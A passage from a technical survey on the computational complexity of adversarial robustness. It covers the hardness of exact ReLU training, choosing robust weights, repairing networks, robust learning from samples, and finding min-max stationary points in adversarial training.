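Treating the products |v|w and |v|b as new unknowns leaves no products of unknowns. If we also guess the sign of v for each unit and which examples activate it, finding a perfect fit means solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. Arora, Basu and colleagues used a search of this kind in 2018 to train such networks to global optimality. Its running time is polynomial in the number of examples but exponential in the number of hidden units and inputs.

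With two outputs, each hidden unit has two output weights, v₁ and v₂. We can move |v₁| inside the ReLU, but v₂/|v₁| still multiplies the unknowns inside it. Bertschinger and colleagues turn this product into constraints of the form xy = 1. Because many weight settings give the same function, they represent a variable by the slope of one linear piece of the network's function rather than by a weight. Training examples determine the function everywhere except on that piece. To add variables, they place an example where several such pieces overlap, so that the contributions of their slopes must sum to its target. To make one slope the inverse of another, they use both outputs, whose kinks must lie in the same places because the outputs share hidden units.

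They also proved that for every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, such as √2), some training problem has a perfect fit using that number and the rationals, but none without it. Rounding or adding more digits therefore never gives an exact solution to such a problem.

### How far the ∃ℝ results apply

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why people train networks by gradient descent and not with the solvers that often succeed on NP-complete problems. This is a reasonable argument for exact training, since no general-purpose solver for ∃ℝ-complete problems works at scale, but it does not explain why gradient descent succeeds. Finding an approximate solution may be easier than finding an exact one. They do not know whether getting within a small margin of the lowest training error is also hard, and they describe their theorem as an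 indication of practical difficulty.

Both ∃ℝ proofs also require the network to fit real-valued targets exactly, whereas a classifier only needs to give the correct label the highest score. If some weights classify every example correctly with no ties, slightly different rational weights do too, so irrational weights are never necessary. Blum and Rivest's theorem does concern classification, but it establishes only NP-completeness. For networks with sigmoid units, which involve the exponential function, researchers do not even know whether any algorithm can always decide if exact training is possible.

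The difficulty of choosing weights depends most on the size of the network. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a ReLU network with more hidden units than examples can fit any data exactly, as long as no input occurs with two different targets. Hard instances must therefore have at least about as many examples as hidden units.

A large enough network can also fit training examples robustly if any two inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm. It can do so by giving each input the label of the nearest training input. A training input perturbed by at most ε is still more than ε from every example with another label, so it keeps the correct label. A ReLU network can compute this rule because the ℓ∞ distance is a maximum of linear functions and max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, with 3,072 values each, this takes roughly 300 million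 ReLUs, and a program can write down the weights without search. The robust training error is zero, but nearest-neighbour classification by pixel values works poorly on new photographs. So fitting a finite list of examples robustly is hard only if the size or structure of the network is limited.

### Some weights such that every perturbation fails

Attacking a given network means finding a perturbation that changes the label. To choose robust weights, one must find weights for which no perturbation changes the label. If weights and inputs have fixed precision, deciding whether such weights exist is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems of the form "there is a choice such that every reply satisfies a condition", where a program can check the condition in polynomial time.

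Even given the right choice, we would have to check every possible reply to confirm the answer, whereas in an NP problem we could confirm it quickly. For robustness, checking the replies means solving the coNP-complete certification problem. Theorists conjecture that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make Σ₂ᵖ problems easy too, whereas P ≠ NP is not known to separate Σ₂ᵖ from NP. Σ₂ᵖ and ∃ℝ extend NP in different ways, since the extra difficulty comes from the replies in Σ₂ᵖ and from polynomial equations in real numbers in ∃ℝ. Neither class is known to contain the other.

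Marro and Lombardi proved (Theorem 3.7) that choosing weights that make a ReLU network robust at a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. An instance consists of an input x, a radius ε, a network with adjustable weights, and a fast test for whether a weight setting is valid. The question is whether some valid weights give every input within ε of x the same label as x.

The printed statement of the theorem has a small error. The problem is written as deciding whether there are weights such that, if they are valid, the network is robust. Any invalid weights meet this condition, because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the answer would be yes whenever at least one weight setting is invalid. The proof in the appendix instead requires weights that are valid and make the network robust, and the theorem holds for that version.

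The proof translates a logic formula R(u, y), whose variables fall into two groups. The question is whether some assignment to u makes R false for every assignment to y. This is a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable in u becomes an adjustable weight. The validity test accepts only the values 0 and 1.
2. Each variable in y becomes an input coordinate, encoded as in the proof that attacking is NP-complete. The input to protect is again the centre of the cube, and the adversary can reach every assignment to y.
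3. The network gives the protected input label 0, whatever the weights. It gives any other input label 1 if R is true for the current weights and that input, and label 0 otherwise.

The network is therefore robust exactly when the weights make R false for every y.

Two formulas with one weight u and one input variable y illustrate the order of play. The defender chooses u, and the adversary then chooses y to try to make the formula true. In "(u or y) and (u or not y)", the defender can choose u = 0. The adversary would then need both y and its negation to be true, which is impossible, so the network is robust. In "(u or y) and (not u or not y)", the adversary answers u = 0 with y = 1 and u = 1 with y = 0. No choice of u is robust, but the adversary has to know u before choosing y.

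With 20 weights and 20 input variables, an exhaustive attack on one network tries about a million assignments. An exhaustive search for robust weights may have to repeat that attack for each of about a million weight settings, which makes about a trillion assignments in total.

### Which weights the defender may use

The theorem depends on the validity test. If all weights are allowed, we can set the last layer's weights to zero, and the network then gives every input the same label. Such a classifier is robust at every point, so the answer is always yes. Marro and Lombardi do not require the network to be accurate, so only the validity test can rule out this solution. In the hard instances, the constants that encode the formula are fixed and the defender can set only the binary switches.

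Requiring a particular label for the single input would not help, since a constant classifier can output that label. Requiring correct labels for several examples rules out constant classifiers, and the set-splitting construction shows that the problem is then at least NP-hard for small threshold networks with free weights. The theorem does not establish whether the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for ReLU networks. Using training examples to force weights to particular values, as Abrahamsen and colleagues do, might prove that it is, but Marro and Lombardi do not attempt this.

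Limiting the weights to 0 and 1 also matters for proving hardness. Wurm analyses the closely related backdoor problem of deciding whether some patch of pixel values forces a network to output a chosen label whatever the rest of the image contains. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the patch can use only a finite list of values, but his proof fails if the values can be any real numbers. For example, a formula with the single clause "u or not u" is true for both truth values of u, so no patch with values 0 or 1 should work. In Wurm's network, however, a pixel value of ½ gives both u and its negation the value 0. The clause then counts as false and the patch works, although ½ corresponds to no truth value. A defender with real-valued weights might be able to use intermediate values in a similar way in other constructions. It is open whether the backdoor problem with real values is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

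### Does the theorem explain why defences fail?

Marro and Lombardi argue that the defender has the harder problem in the worst case, because attacking a ReLU network is NP-complete while choosing robust weights is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They connect this to the many defences that later attacks broke. They acknowledge that the theorems are about the worst case, but argue that similar gaps matter in practice elsewhere. For example, SAT solvers, which decide ordinary logic formulas, handle far larger instances than solvers for formulas with "there is" followed by "for every". They add that trained networks can compute complicated functions and that robustness requires a statement about every nearby input.

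The comparison with logic solvers is relevant, but they find exact answers. Attackers and defenders of large networks both use gradient methods, which have no such guarantee, so the difference in complexity between the exact problems does not necessarily carry over to them. Adversarial training on CIFAR10 took only eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, a small increase compared with the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

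The history of broken defences does not clearly support the argument either. Most of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined relied on masked gradients, so their designers' own attacks had missed existing adversarial examples. The designers had failed to solve the inner problem, which would have misled them even if choosing robust weights were no harder than attacking. Adversarial training, the most direct approach to the "there is, for every" problem, withstood attack better.

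Marro and Lombardi also note that an attacker can query the finished model and work on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect a large part of the input space without losing much accuracy. The attacker would have these advantages even if both problems were in the same complexity class. The theorem is consistent with the record of broken defences, but there is no good evidence that the gap between the classes caused those defences to fail.

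The asymmetry also depends on who commits first. In training, the defender fixes the weights and then the adversary responds. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack defence reverses this order. It runs an exact attack on each input it receives and flags the input if any point within ε has a different label. If an adversary changes x by at most ε to produce an x′ with a different label, the defence flags x′ because x is within ε of it.

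To fool the defence, an adversary with a larger budget must find a modified input whose whole neighbourhood has the wrong label. This problem again has the form "there exists an input such that, for every nearby input", and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the defence is NP-hard. The defence also flags every unmodified input near a boundary between labels, so it would flag every input on a network that is robust nowhere. Marro and Lombardi expect the defence to be easy to fool in practice if the adversary's budget is much larger than ε.

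### Repairing a trained network

A more realistic restriction on the weights arises when someone wants to fix an existing network without changing it much. Wurm defines such a repair problem in a preprint of September 2026. Given a network, a region of inputs, a region of acceptable outputs and a number k, the problem is to decide whether changing at most k weights, within given limits, can make the network produce an acceptable output for every input in the region. For local robustness, the input region would be a cube around an image, and the acceptable outputs would be those that give the correct label the highest score.

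If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, as in a network that stores its weights as small integers, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, because we can guess the new weights and then solve an ordinary verification problem. If the weights can take any real value, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a system of polynomial conditions for every value of other real numbers. The real-valued problem combines both sources of difficulty, since weights multiply each other and the condition must hold for every input.

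These are only upper bounds. Wurm conjectures but does not prove that the two versions are complete for their classes, so repair could be easier. Repair tools usually search over real-valued weights and then round them. According to Wurm's analysis, this replaces one problem with another, and the rounded weights need their own check.

Wurm does prove a related result that isolates the role of multiplication. For networks whose units all pass on their weighted sums unchanged, the usual verification questions are linear programs and therefore easy. If each weight can instead take any value in its own small interval, it becomes ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some weights and some input produce a given kind of output. This remains true if the intervals shrink as the network grows. The proof reads one uncertain weight in two places, once as a factor and once as an output, which is enough to force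 two unknowns to be inverses of each other. No ReLU is involved, and nothing is being minimized. (Wurm discloses that a language model proposed some of the problem definitions and drafted arguments, and states that he checked every proof.)

### Learning a robust classifier from samples

In all the problems so far, the algorithm receives a fixed list of examples or a fixed network. A learning algorithm receives random examples from a distribution and has to do well on new ones. It may also be free to choose any kind of classifier. Hardness of fitting does not imply hardness of learning, and Bertschinger and colleagues say they know of no direct implication from their theorem. Conversely, a network can fit robustly without learning much, as the nearest-neighbour network above does.

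Some tasks have a robust classifier that is hard to learn. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which a few examples contain enough information to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn one. An efficient algorithm can learn an accurate but fragile linear classifier for the same task. Statistical-query algorithms receive only approximate averages over the distribution, not individual examples, and gradient descent on an average loss is roughly of this type. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms. A 2018 companion paper by the same group rules out all efficient algorithms for another task, under the cryptographic assumption that factoring large numbers is hard.

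*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) bases one of its constructions on learning parity with noise. In that problem, each example is a random string of bits, and its label tells whether the number of ones in a fixed, secret set of positions is odd or even. A small random fraction of the labels is wrong. The construction relies on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the secret positions.

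In a simplified construction, each string becomes an image in which every bit is a black or white pixel, with value 0 or 1. One more pixel has the value 0.53 if the label is odd and 0.47 if it is even, and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

- An ordinary learner can read the label from the extra pixel and is always right.
- The adversary can set the extra pixel to 0.5 in every image, which removes that information. It cannot turn a black pixel into a white one.
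- A classifier that knows the secret positions can round the remaining pixels and count the ones. If 1% of the labels are wrong, its robust accuracy is 99%.
- A learner that does clearly better than 50% against this adversary must predict the label from the random bits alone, which would break the assumption.

So a robust classifier exists and an ordinary one is trivial to learn, but if the assumption is true, no efficient algorithm can find a robust one.

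Marro and Lombardi incorrectly describe learning parity with noise as NP-hard. Finding the positions whose parity matches as many labels as possible is NP-hard for an arbitrary list of labelled strings, but in learning parity with noise the strings and errors are random. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that the random version is hard, so its hardness is a separate assumption about average instances.

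Degwekar and colleagues also built tasks under other assumptions. Assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, they built another task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn. Assuming that some functions are hard to compute on average, they built a task that has a robust classifier but no efficient one. They also proved a converse, that any task with such a gap would yield a cryptographic tool such as a one-way function. The converse does not rule out these gaps in natural data, though it may make them seem unlikely, and nobody knows whether photographs contain one.

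### Degree-2 polynomials

Requiring robustness provably makes learning computationally harder for polynomial threshold functions, a natural class of classifiers that predict the sign of a polynomial p(x). Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied how well a polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions when at least one of them has zero robust error at radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm. The algorithm must return a polynomial threshold function with small robust error at a possibly smaller radius ε/γ. The factor γ measures the loss of robustness, with γ = 1 meaning no loss.

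Without an adversary, polynomial classifiers of any fixed degree are easy to learn. A quadratic polynomial in 784 variables has 308,505 coefficients, and its value at a given input is linear in them. Each training example therefore gives one linear inequality in the coefficients, and a linear program finds values that satisfy all the inequalities.

With an adversary, each example requires p to have the right sign on a whole cube. Every point of the cube still gives a linear inequality in the coefficients, so the set of robust coefficients is convex, but there are infinitely many inequalities. Checking whether given coefficients satisfy them all requires finding the extreme value of a quadratic over a cube, which is NP-hard for the same reason as MAX-CUT. So the outer problem can be hard even when it is convex in the weights, because the inner problem is hard.

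For linear classifiers, the inner problem has an exact formula, and Awasthi and colleagues achieve γ = 1. For degree 2, they use an approximate attack that either finds an adversarial example within γε or proves that none exists within ε. Each adversarial example gives an inequality that the current coefficients violate, which the learning algorithm can use to improve them. This gives γ of order √(log n) for n inputs. CIFAR10 has 3,072 inputs, and √(ln 3,072) is about 2.8, so the guaranteed radius is smaller than ε by about that factor, up to a constant.

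Their lower bounds show that some loss is unavoidable. For γ = 1 and degree 2 or higher, it is computationally hard to find a classifier in the class with any constant error below ¼, even though a perfectly robust one exists. For larger γ, the limit depends on how hard it is to approximate quadratic programming, the problem of maximizing a quadratic over the corners of a cube. If approximating that maximum within a factor η is NP-hard, then robust learning is NP-hard for any γ that grows more slowly than √η. Known hardness results allow η to be as large as some small power of log n, but they assume that NP problems cannot be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The bounds cover only algorithms that must return a polynomial threshold function, so an algorithm that may return another kind of classifier could still do better.

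## Stationary points of the min-max problem

When a non-convex minimization problem is too hard to solve, people usually settle for a stationary point, which gradient descent finds quickly if the function is smooth. The min-max counterpart is a pair of weights and perturbation at which neither descent on the weights nor ascent on the perturbation makes progress to first order. Such pairs always exist for smooth objectives on bounded sets, but finding one is hard in general. The weights in a stationary pair may also have the highest possible worst-case loss.

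### Stationary pairs and the worst-case loss

Suppose a defender picks θ to lower a smooth function f(θ, δ) and an adversary picks δ to raise it, each from its own box. A pair (θ, δ) is stationary to accuracy τ if, for all allowed θ′ and δ′,

$$-\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\le\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_\delta f(\theta,\delta)\cdot(\delta'-\delta)\le\tau.$$

The left-hand sides estimate the gain from moving to θ′ or δ′, using the slopes at the current pair. An exact stationary pair has τ = 0, and Brouwer's theorem shows that one exists. The map that moves θ one step down the gradient and δ one step up it, then projects both back into their boxes, is continuous and sends a bounded box to itself. It therefore leaves some pair unchanged, and that pair is stationary.

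Take f(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. For a given δ, f is convex in θ and has its only minimum at θ = δ, so the first condition holds only there. The slope in δ is also zero at θ = δ, so the second condition holds too. The stationary pairs are therefore exactly those with θ = δ, and f is 0 at all of them.

The worst-case loss is (1 + |θ|)², because the adversary's best reply is the end of the interval farther from θ. It is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 1 and the worst perturbations are δ = 1 and δ = −1. Neither (0, 1) nor (0, −1) is stationary, since the defender can lower f by moving θ towards δ. The pair (1, 1) is stationary, although the worst-case loss at θ = 1 is 4, the highest possible.

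Simultaneous descent and ascent can converge to this pair. If they start at θ = 0 and δ = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, both slopes have size 1, so the first step raises θ to 0.1 and δ to 0.6. Both keep rising at the same rate until δ reaches the end of its interval at 1, when θ is 0.5. After that, θ closes a fifth of the remaining gap at every step and converges to 1. The loss at the current pair falls from 0.25 to 0, while the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 4.

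Adversarial training instead starts a new search for δ before every weight update. If that search finds the worst δ, each update lowers the worst-case loss until θ is within about one update of 0. After that, δ keeps jumping between −1 and 1 as θ crosses zero, so the pair never settles. Even local ascent from a uniformly random start works here if it runs until it stops. It ends at 1 with probability (1 − θ)/2 and at −1 otherwise, so the average slope in θ is 4θ, which also pushes θ towards 0. In this example, training finds the best weight without approaching a stationary pair.

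The mismatch comes from the inner problem. If f were concave in δ, every minimizer of the worst-case loss would form a stationary pair with at least one of its worst perturbations. But measurements by Mądry and colleagues showed that the loss of trained networks is not concave in δ.

A stronger condition than stationarity is that the pair (θ, δ) makes each side's choice the best possible reply to the other's. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, show that such a pair need not exist, using the example (θ − δ)² on the unit square. They prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even if each side may fall short of its best reply by a constant amount.

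They also study the intermediate case, where a pair qualifies if neither side can gain τ or more by moving a distance of at most r. Let G be a bound on the slope of f and L a bound on how fast the slope changes. If r is below τ/G, every pair qualifies, because no move that short changes f by τ. If r is below √(2τ/L), some pair always qualifies, and finding one is equivalent to finding an approximate fixed point of the descent-ascent map. If r is comparable to the size of the set, there may be no such pair. In the example at (0, 0), the adversary gains only 0.0025 by moving 0.05, but gains 1 by moving to the end.

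### Cycling

Gradient descent on a single function reaches a stationary point because the function's value keeps falling. If the slope changes at a rate of at most L, a suitable step lowers the value by at least the squared slope divided by 2L, so k steps with the slope above τ lower it by at least kτ²/(2L). With L = 1, τ = 0.01 and a function whose values span a range of 1, the slope can stay above τ for at most 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables.

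With an adversary, no such quantity keeps falling. Let f(θ, δ) = θδ. The only stationary pair is (0, 0) if both variables range over the interval from −1 to 1, or over the whole real line. Simultaneous updates with step size η give

$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,\delta, \qquad \delta' = \delta+\eta\,\theta, \qquad \theta'^2+\delta'^2=(1+\eta^2)(\theta^2+\delta^2).$$

With η = 0.1, the pair (1, 1) moves to (0.9, 1.1), and its squared distance from the origin grows from 2 to 2.02. Without the box, the squared distance reaches about 5.4 after 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

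The extragradient method does reverse it. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point. From (1, 1), the trial point is (0.9, 1.1) and the actual move leads to (0.89, 1.09), whose squared distance from the origin is 1.9802, down from 2. Cycling alone therefore does not show that a problem is computationally hard, because a slightly different method can sometimes solve it easily.

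Choosing a new worst-case perturbation before each update also works for the loss θδ, where δ is between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, so a defender that starts at θ = 1 and takes steps of 0.1 reaches the minimum at θ = 0 in ten updates.

But cycles matter for the hardness proofs. Suppose the two sides start at (1, 1) on the same box and take turns making their best move. The defender moves to (−1, 1), the adversary to (−1, −1), the defender to (1, −1), and the adversary back to (1, 1). The values of f are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1. If both sides were minimizing f, its value would fall with every move, so they could never return to an earlier pair.

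Daskalakis and colleagues point out a further consequence for anyone who wants to hide a long improving path inside a function. In a minimization problem, the value at each point depends on how far along the path the point lies, so one must know its position to assign the right value. In a min-max problem, the values can repeat every few steps, so one can compute them from the local shape of the path alone.

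### Which cases are tractable

*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) collects the known results for smooth functions when the defender and the adversary choose from separate sets. A query returns the function's value and gradient at one point. The number of variables each of them controls is d.

| Problem | What an algorithm can find | Queries |
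|---|---|---|
| convex in θ, concave in δ | an approximate global solution | polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
| non-convex minimization, no adversary | a stationary point | about 1/τ² |
| non-convex in θ, concave in δ | a stationary pair | polynomial in d and 1/τ |
| non-convex in θ, non-concave in δ | a stationary pair | exponential in some power of d, if τ shrinks like a power of 1/d |

In the third case, an algorithm can solve the inner problem for each θ, so the remaining problem is much like ordinary minimization. Sinha and colleagues bring the inner problem into this case by penalizing large perturbations. Adversarial training of deep networks with a fixed perturbation set belongs in the last row, if it fits any row.

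Some problems in the last row have extra structure that makes them tractable. Cai and Zheng, in *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, assume the weak Minty condition. Roughly, this means there is a solution such that the descent-ascent direction at any point leads away from it by at most a limited amount. For θδ, the direction is always perpendicular to the line to the origin, so the condition holds. Under this assumption, a method that computes one gradient per step has an error of order 1/√T after T steps. To apply this result to adversarial training, one would first have to prove that the losses of deep networks satisfy the condition.

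### PPAD

The hardness results for the last row use the class PPAD, whose defining problem is called End-of-the-Line. An instance is a directed graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The graph is too large to list, so two small programs describe it by computing the vertices before and after any given one. Vertex 0 has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another vertex where a path starts or ends.

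For example, when n = 3, the graph could consist of the path 0 → 5 → 3 → 6, the loop 1 → 4 → 7 → 1, and the isolated vertex 2. The answer is 6, where the path ends. Every such graph has an answer because the path from 0 must end somewhere: running into a loop or returning to 0 would give some vertex a second incoming arrow or give vertex 0 its first. The obvious method is to follow the path, but when n = 300 it can be up to 2³⁰⁰ vertices long.

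PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to the End-of-the-Line problem. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game whose payoffs need not sum to zero are both PPAD-complete. Theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these problems. The assumption PPAD ≠ P is stronger than P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make PPAD problems solvable in polynomial time too. PPAD problems cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, because they always have a solution.

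Ordinary minimization also has a guaranteed solution, but it belongs to a smaller class called CLS, which consists of the problems in both PPAD and PLS. PLS is the class of local search problems in which every step improves some score. Minimization is hard only at extremely high accuracy, since moderate accuracy is easy to reach under the 1/τ² bound.

### From joint constraints to separate ones

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-complete when the constraints are joint, meaning that the values allowed for one variable depend on the other. They also proved that any algorithm that accesses the objective only through queries needs exponentially many. The constraints in adversarial training are not joint, because the allowed perturbations don't depend on the current weights.

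Joint constraints are powerful enough to make even simple objectives hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, start from a linear variational inequality. Given a linear function F(z) = Dz + c, this problem asks for a point z of the box with F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every other point z′. Finding one is PPAD-hard. They use the objective

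$$f(\theta,\delta)=(\theta-\delta)\cdot F(\theta)$$

and require every coordinate of θ and δ to be nearly equal. The slope in θ is then almost F(θ), and the slope in δ is −F(θ), so both conditions for a stationary pair say that θ approximately solves the inequality. The objective is quadratic in θ and linear in δ. With separate constraints this would be a tractable case, so the hardness comes from the constraint.

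Without a constraint linking θ and δ, it is hard to keep them close. If the defender lowers the loss by moving θ toward δ, the adversary raises it by moving δ away, as with the loss (θ − δ)². *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) overcomes this difficulty and proves PPAD-hardness when θ and δ are constrained to separate boxes.

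Their proof combines the linear inequality with a second PPAD-hard problem, which asks for consistent values in a logic circuit with loops. Each node of the circuit has the value 0, 1 or undefined. The construction works as follows:

1. Every node gets its own block of defender's variables and adversary's variables. If the two blocks are far apart, the node counts as 1, and if they are close, it counts as 0.
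2. Each gate computes from its inputs what its output node should be. If the answer is 1, the gate switches on a copy of the linear inequality inside the output node.
3. If the node's two blocks are then far apart, the gate has worked. If they are close, the node satisfies the old joint constraint by accident, and its variables solve the linear inequality.

Any stationary pair therefore solves at least one of the two hard problems. One complication is that a node's variables also affect the gates it feeds, which adds an unwanted term of unknown size to the slopes. Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each node n copies of its variables and add a different counter-term to each copy. The unwanted term grows no faster than log n, while the counter-terms cover a range proportional to n, so in some copies the two terms nearly cancel.

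This theorem assumes PPAD ≠ P. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved the exponential query bound in the table without any unproved assumption. They added gates to the circuit, and an algorithm can learn how these gates behave only by querying them. The bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time between queries and each query also returns higher derivatives up to any fixed order.

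Both theorems are asymptotic, and their constants are far outside the practical range. Even the smallest instances of Bernasconi and Castiglioni use more than 10¹⁹ copies per node and an accuracy below 10⁻⁴². Following the sizes through the proof of the query bound gives a number of queries exponential in about d^{1/36}, which is about 1.8 for a billion variables. Sharper constructions might improve these figures, but neither theorem currently implies a useful lower bound for a problem of realistic size.

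It is also open whether finding a stationary pair is hard at a fixed accuracy, such as τ = 0.01. The query bound applies only when τ shrinks as the number of variables grows, so it does not rule out an algorithm that is efficient at every fixed accuracy.

### Two variables and quadratic objectives

The constructions above need many variables. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026), Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues study the smallest case, where each side controls a single number between 0 and 1. They prove that finding an approximate fixed point of the descent-ascent map is CLS-hard, a weaker result than PPAD-hardness, and that every deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√τ queries in the worst case.

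For an accuracy of 10⁻⁸, that is about 10,000 queries up to a constant factor. Repeatedly halving an interval finds a zero of a continuous function of one variable to the same accuracy in 27 steps. The result rules out a similarly fast method for two variables, but 10,000 queries still take little compute. Gradient methods can nevertheless fail in two dimensions. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2021) shows that a wide class of them can converge, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to sets that contain no stationary pair. A fine enough grid would find a stationary pair of such a problem to moderate accuracy, so these failures are due to the methods rather than the difficulty of the problem.

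Earlier hardness proofs for separate constraints used functions defined by circuits or oracles, but two papers of June 2026 showed that the problem is hard even for quadratic objectives. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials without squared terms, in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved PPAD-completeness for quadratic objectives. Both results hold even when the required accuracy shrinks only like a power of 1/d. At that accuracy, minimizing the same kind of polynomial to a stationary point is easy.

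Both papers first prove hardness for cubic polynomials and then remove the cubic terms. This removal can only be approximate, because a quadratic objective always has a stationary pair with rational coordinates, while some cubic objectives have only irrational ones. Anagnostides and colleagues replace z³ by its tangents. The tangent at a point p is 3p²z − 2p³, and on the interval from 0 to 1 the highest tangent at z is close to z³. New variables assign a weight to each tangent, and at a stationary pair these weights approximately select the highest tangent. Since each tangent is linear in z, its product with a weight has degree at most two.

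For example, at z = 0.6 the tangents to z³ at 0, 0.5 and 1 have the values 0, 0.2 and −0.2. The maximizing side chooses the tangent at 0.5, which has slope 0.75, whereas z³ has value 0.216 and slope 1.08. Both errors shrink with more tangents. The slope matters most because it determines which pairs are stationary.

### Do these theorems apply to adversarial training?

The theorems cover classes of functions, and a class can be hard even if the small part of it made up of neural network losses is easy. The quadratic results make hardness for networks more plausible, since network losses contain many products of variables. To prove it, someone would still have to encode the hard polynomials in a network's loss on a list of training examples.

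For ordinary networks with free weights, such an encoding cannot succeed unless PPAD = P, because one can write down a stationary pair without any search. Take a network with a hidden layer of smooth units, set all its weights to zero, and choose the output biases so that the predicted probabilities equal the class frequencies in the training set. Then:

- The output does not depend on the input, so the loss has zero slope in every perturbation.
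- The slope in each output bias is the average difference between a predicted probability and a class frequency, which is zero.
- The slope in each output weight is the same average times the constant value of a hidden unit, so it is zero as well.
- The slopes in the first layer's weights and biases contain the output weights as factors, so they vanish too.

This is an exact stationary pair for every choice of perturbations. On CIFAR10, where all ten classes are equally frequent, it gives each class a probability of 1/10 and has a loss of log 10, about 2.30. Like the constant classifier that made choosing robust weights trivial when no restriction applied, it is robust but no more accurate than chance. A theorem about training would have to exclude this solution, either by fixing some of the weights or by requiring a stationary pair with a loss below a given value. With a bound on the loss,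 such a pair might not exist, so the problem would no longer belong to PPAD and would need a different kind of hardness proof.

Several other assumptions also fail in practice, but these problems look easier to fix. ReLU losses have kinks, so the descent-ascent map is not continuous and Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly, a problem that smooth units avoid. Weights are usually unbounded, so an exact stationary pair may not exist. For instance, the slope of log(1 + e⁻ʷ) is never zero, though its size is below 0.01 once w exceeds 4.6. Restricting the weights to a large box would ensure that a stationary pair exists.

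Each training example also has its own perturbation, and for fixed weights these perturbations don't interact. In the hard objectives, any of the adversary's variables may interact. This difference doesn't in principle prevent adversarial training from encoding a hard objective, since a single example with many input dimensions could hold all of the adversary's variables.

A more basic difference is that training aims to minimize the worst-case loss. For (θ − δ)², a method can do this without finding a stationary pair, and it can also find a stationary pair where the worst-case loss is as high as possible. Proving that one task is hard therefore doesn't prove that the other is. Minimizing the worst-case loss exactly is hard for general networks, but the proofs rely on the hardness of ordinary training and of the inner problem.

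Bernasconi and Castiglioni nevertheless present their theorem as a fundamental reason for the difficulty of training generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one generates data and the other is trained to detect it) and "adversarial systems". They argue that non-convexity cannot be the explanation, because gradient descent works despite it in ordinary minimization. That is a fair criticism of the usual explanation, but it doesn't establish theirs. Only one of the four works they cite for the difficulty has adversarial training in its title. That work concerns algorithmic stability, which usually means how little the trained model depends on any single training example. A model can be unstable in this sense even if training has found a stationary pair.

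Supporting the link between computational hardness and troubled training would first require a hardness theorem for the losses of realistic networks. The theorem would have to exclude useless solutions, hold at the accuracy training needs, and cover typical data and weights, not only the worst instances. One would then have to show that troubled training runs are far from any good stationary pair, and that better methods with similar computing budgets do not reach one either. Oscillation alone would not be enough, because simultaneous updates oscillate even on the simple objective θδ.

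The evidence on adversarial training so far doesn't suggest such an explanation. Mądry and colleagues saw the training loss fall steadily. Catastrophic overfitting, the best-documented sudden breakdown, comes from the failure of a one-step attack.

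## Gradients and the loss surface in weight space

Each weight update in adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs, treating those inputs as fixed. This is the gradient of the worst-case loss if the attack has found the worst perturbation and no other is equally bad. Otherwise, the update can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step.

### Danskin's theorem

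For one training example, let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the perturbation set S. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the slope of φ. As *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) states it, the theorem needs three conditions:

- S is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For every δ in S, the loss is differentiable in θ.
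- The gradient ∇_θL is continuous in θ and δ together.

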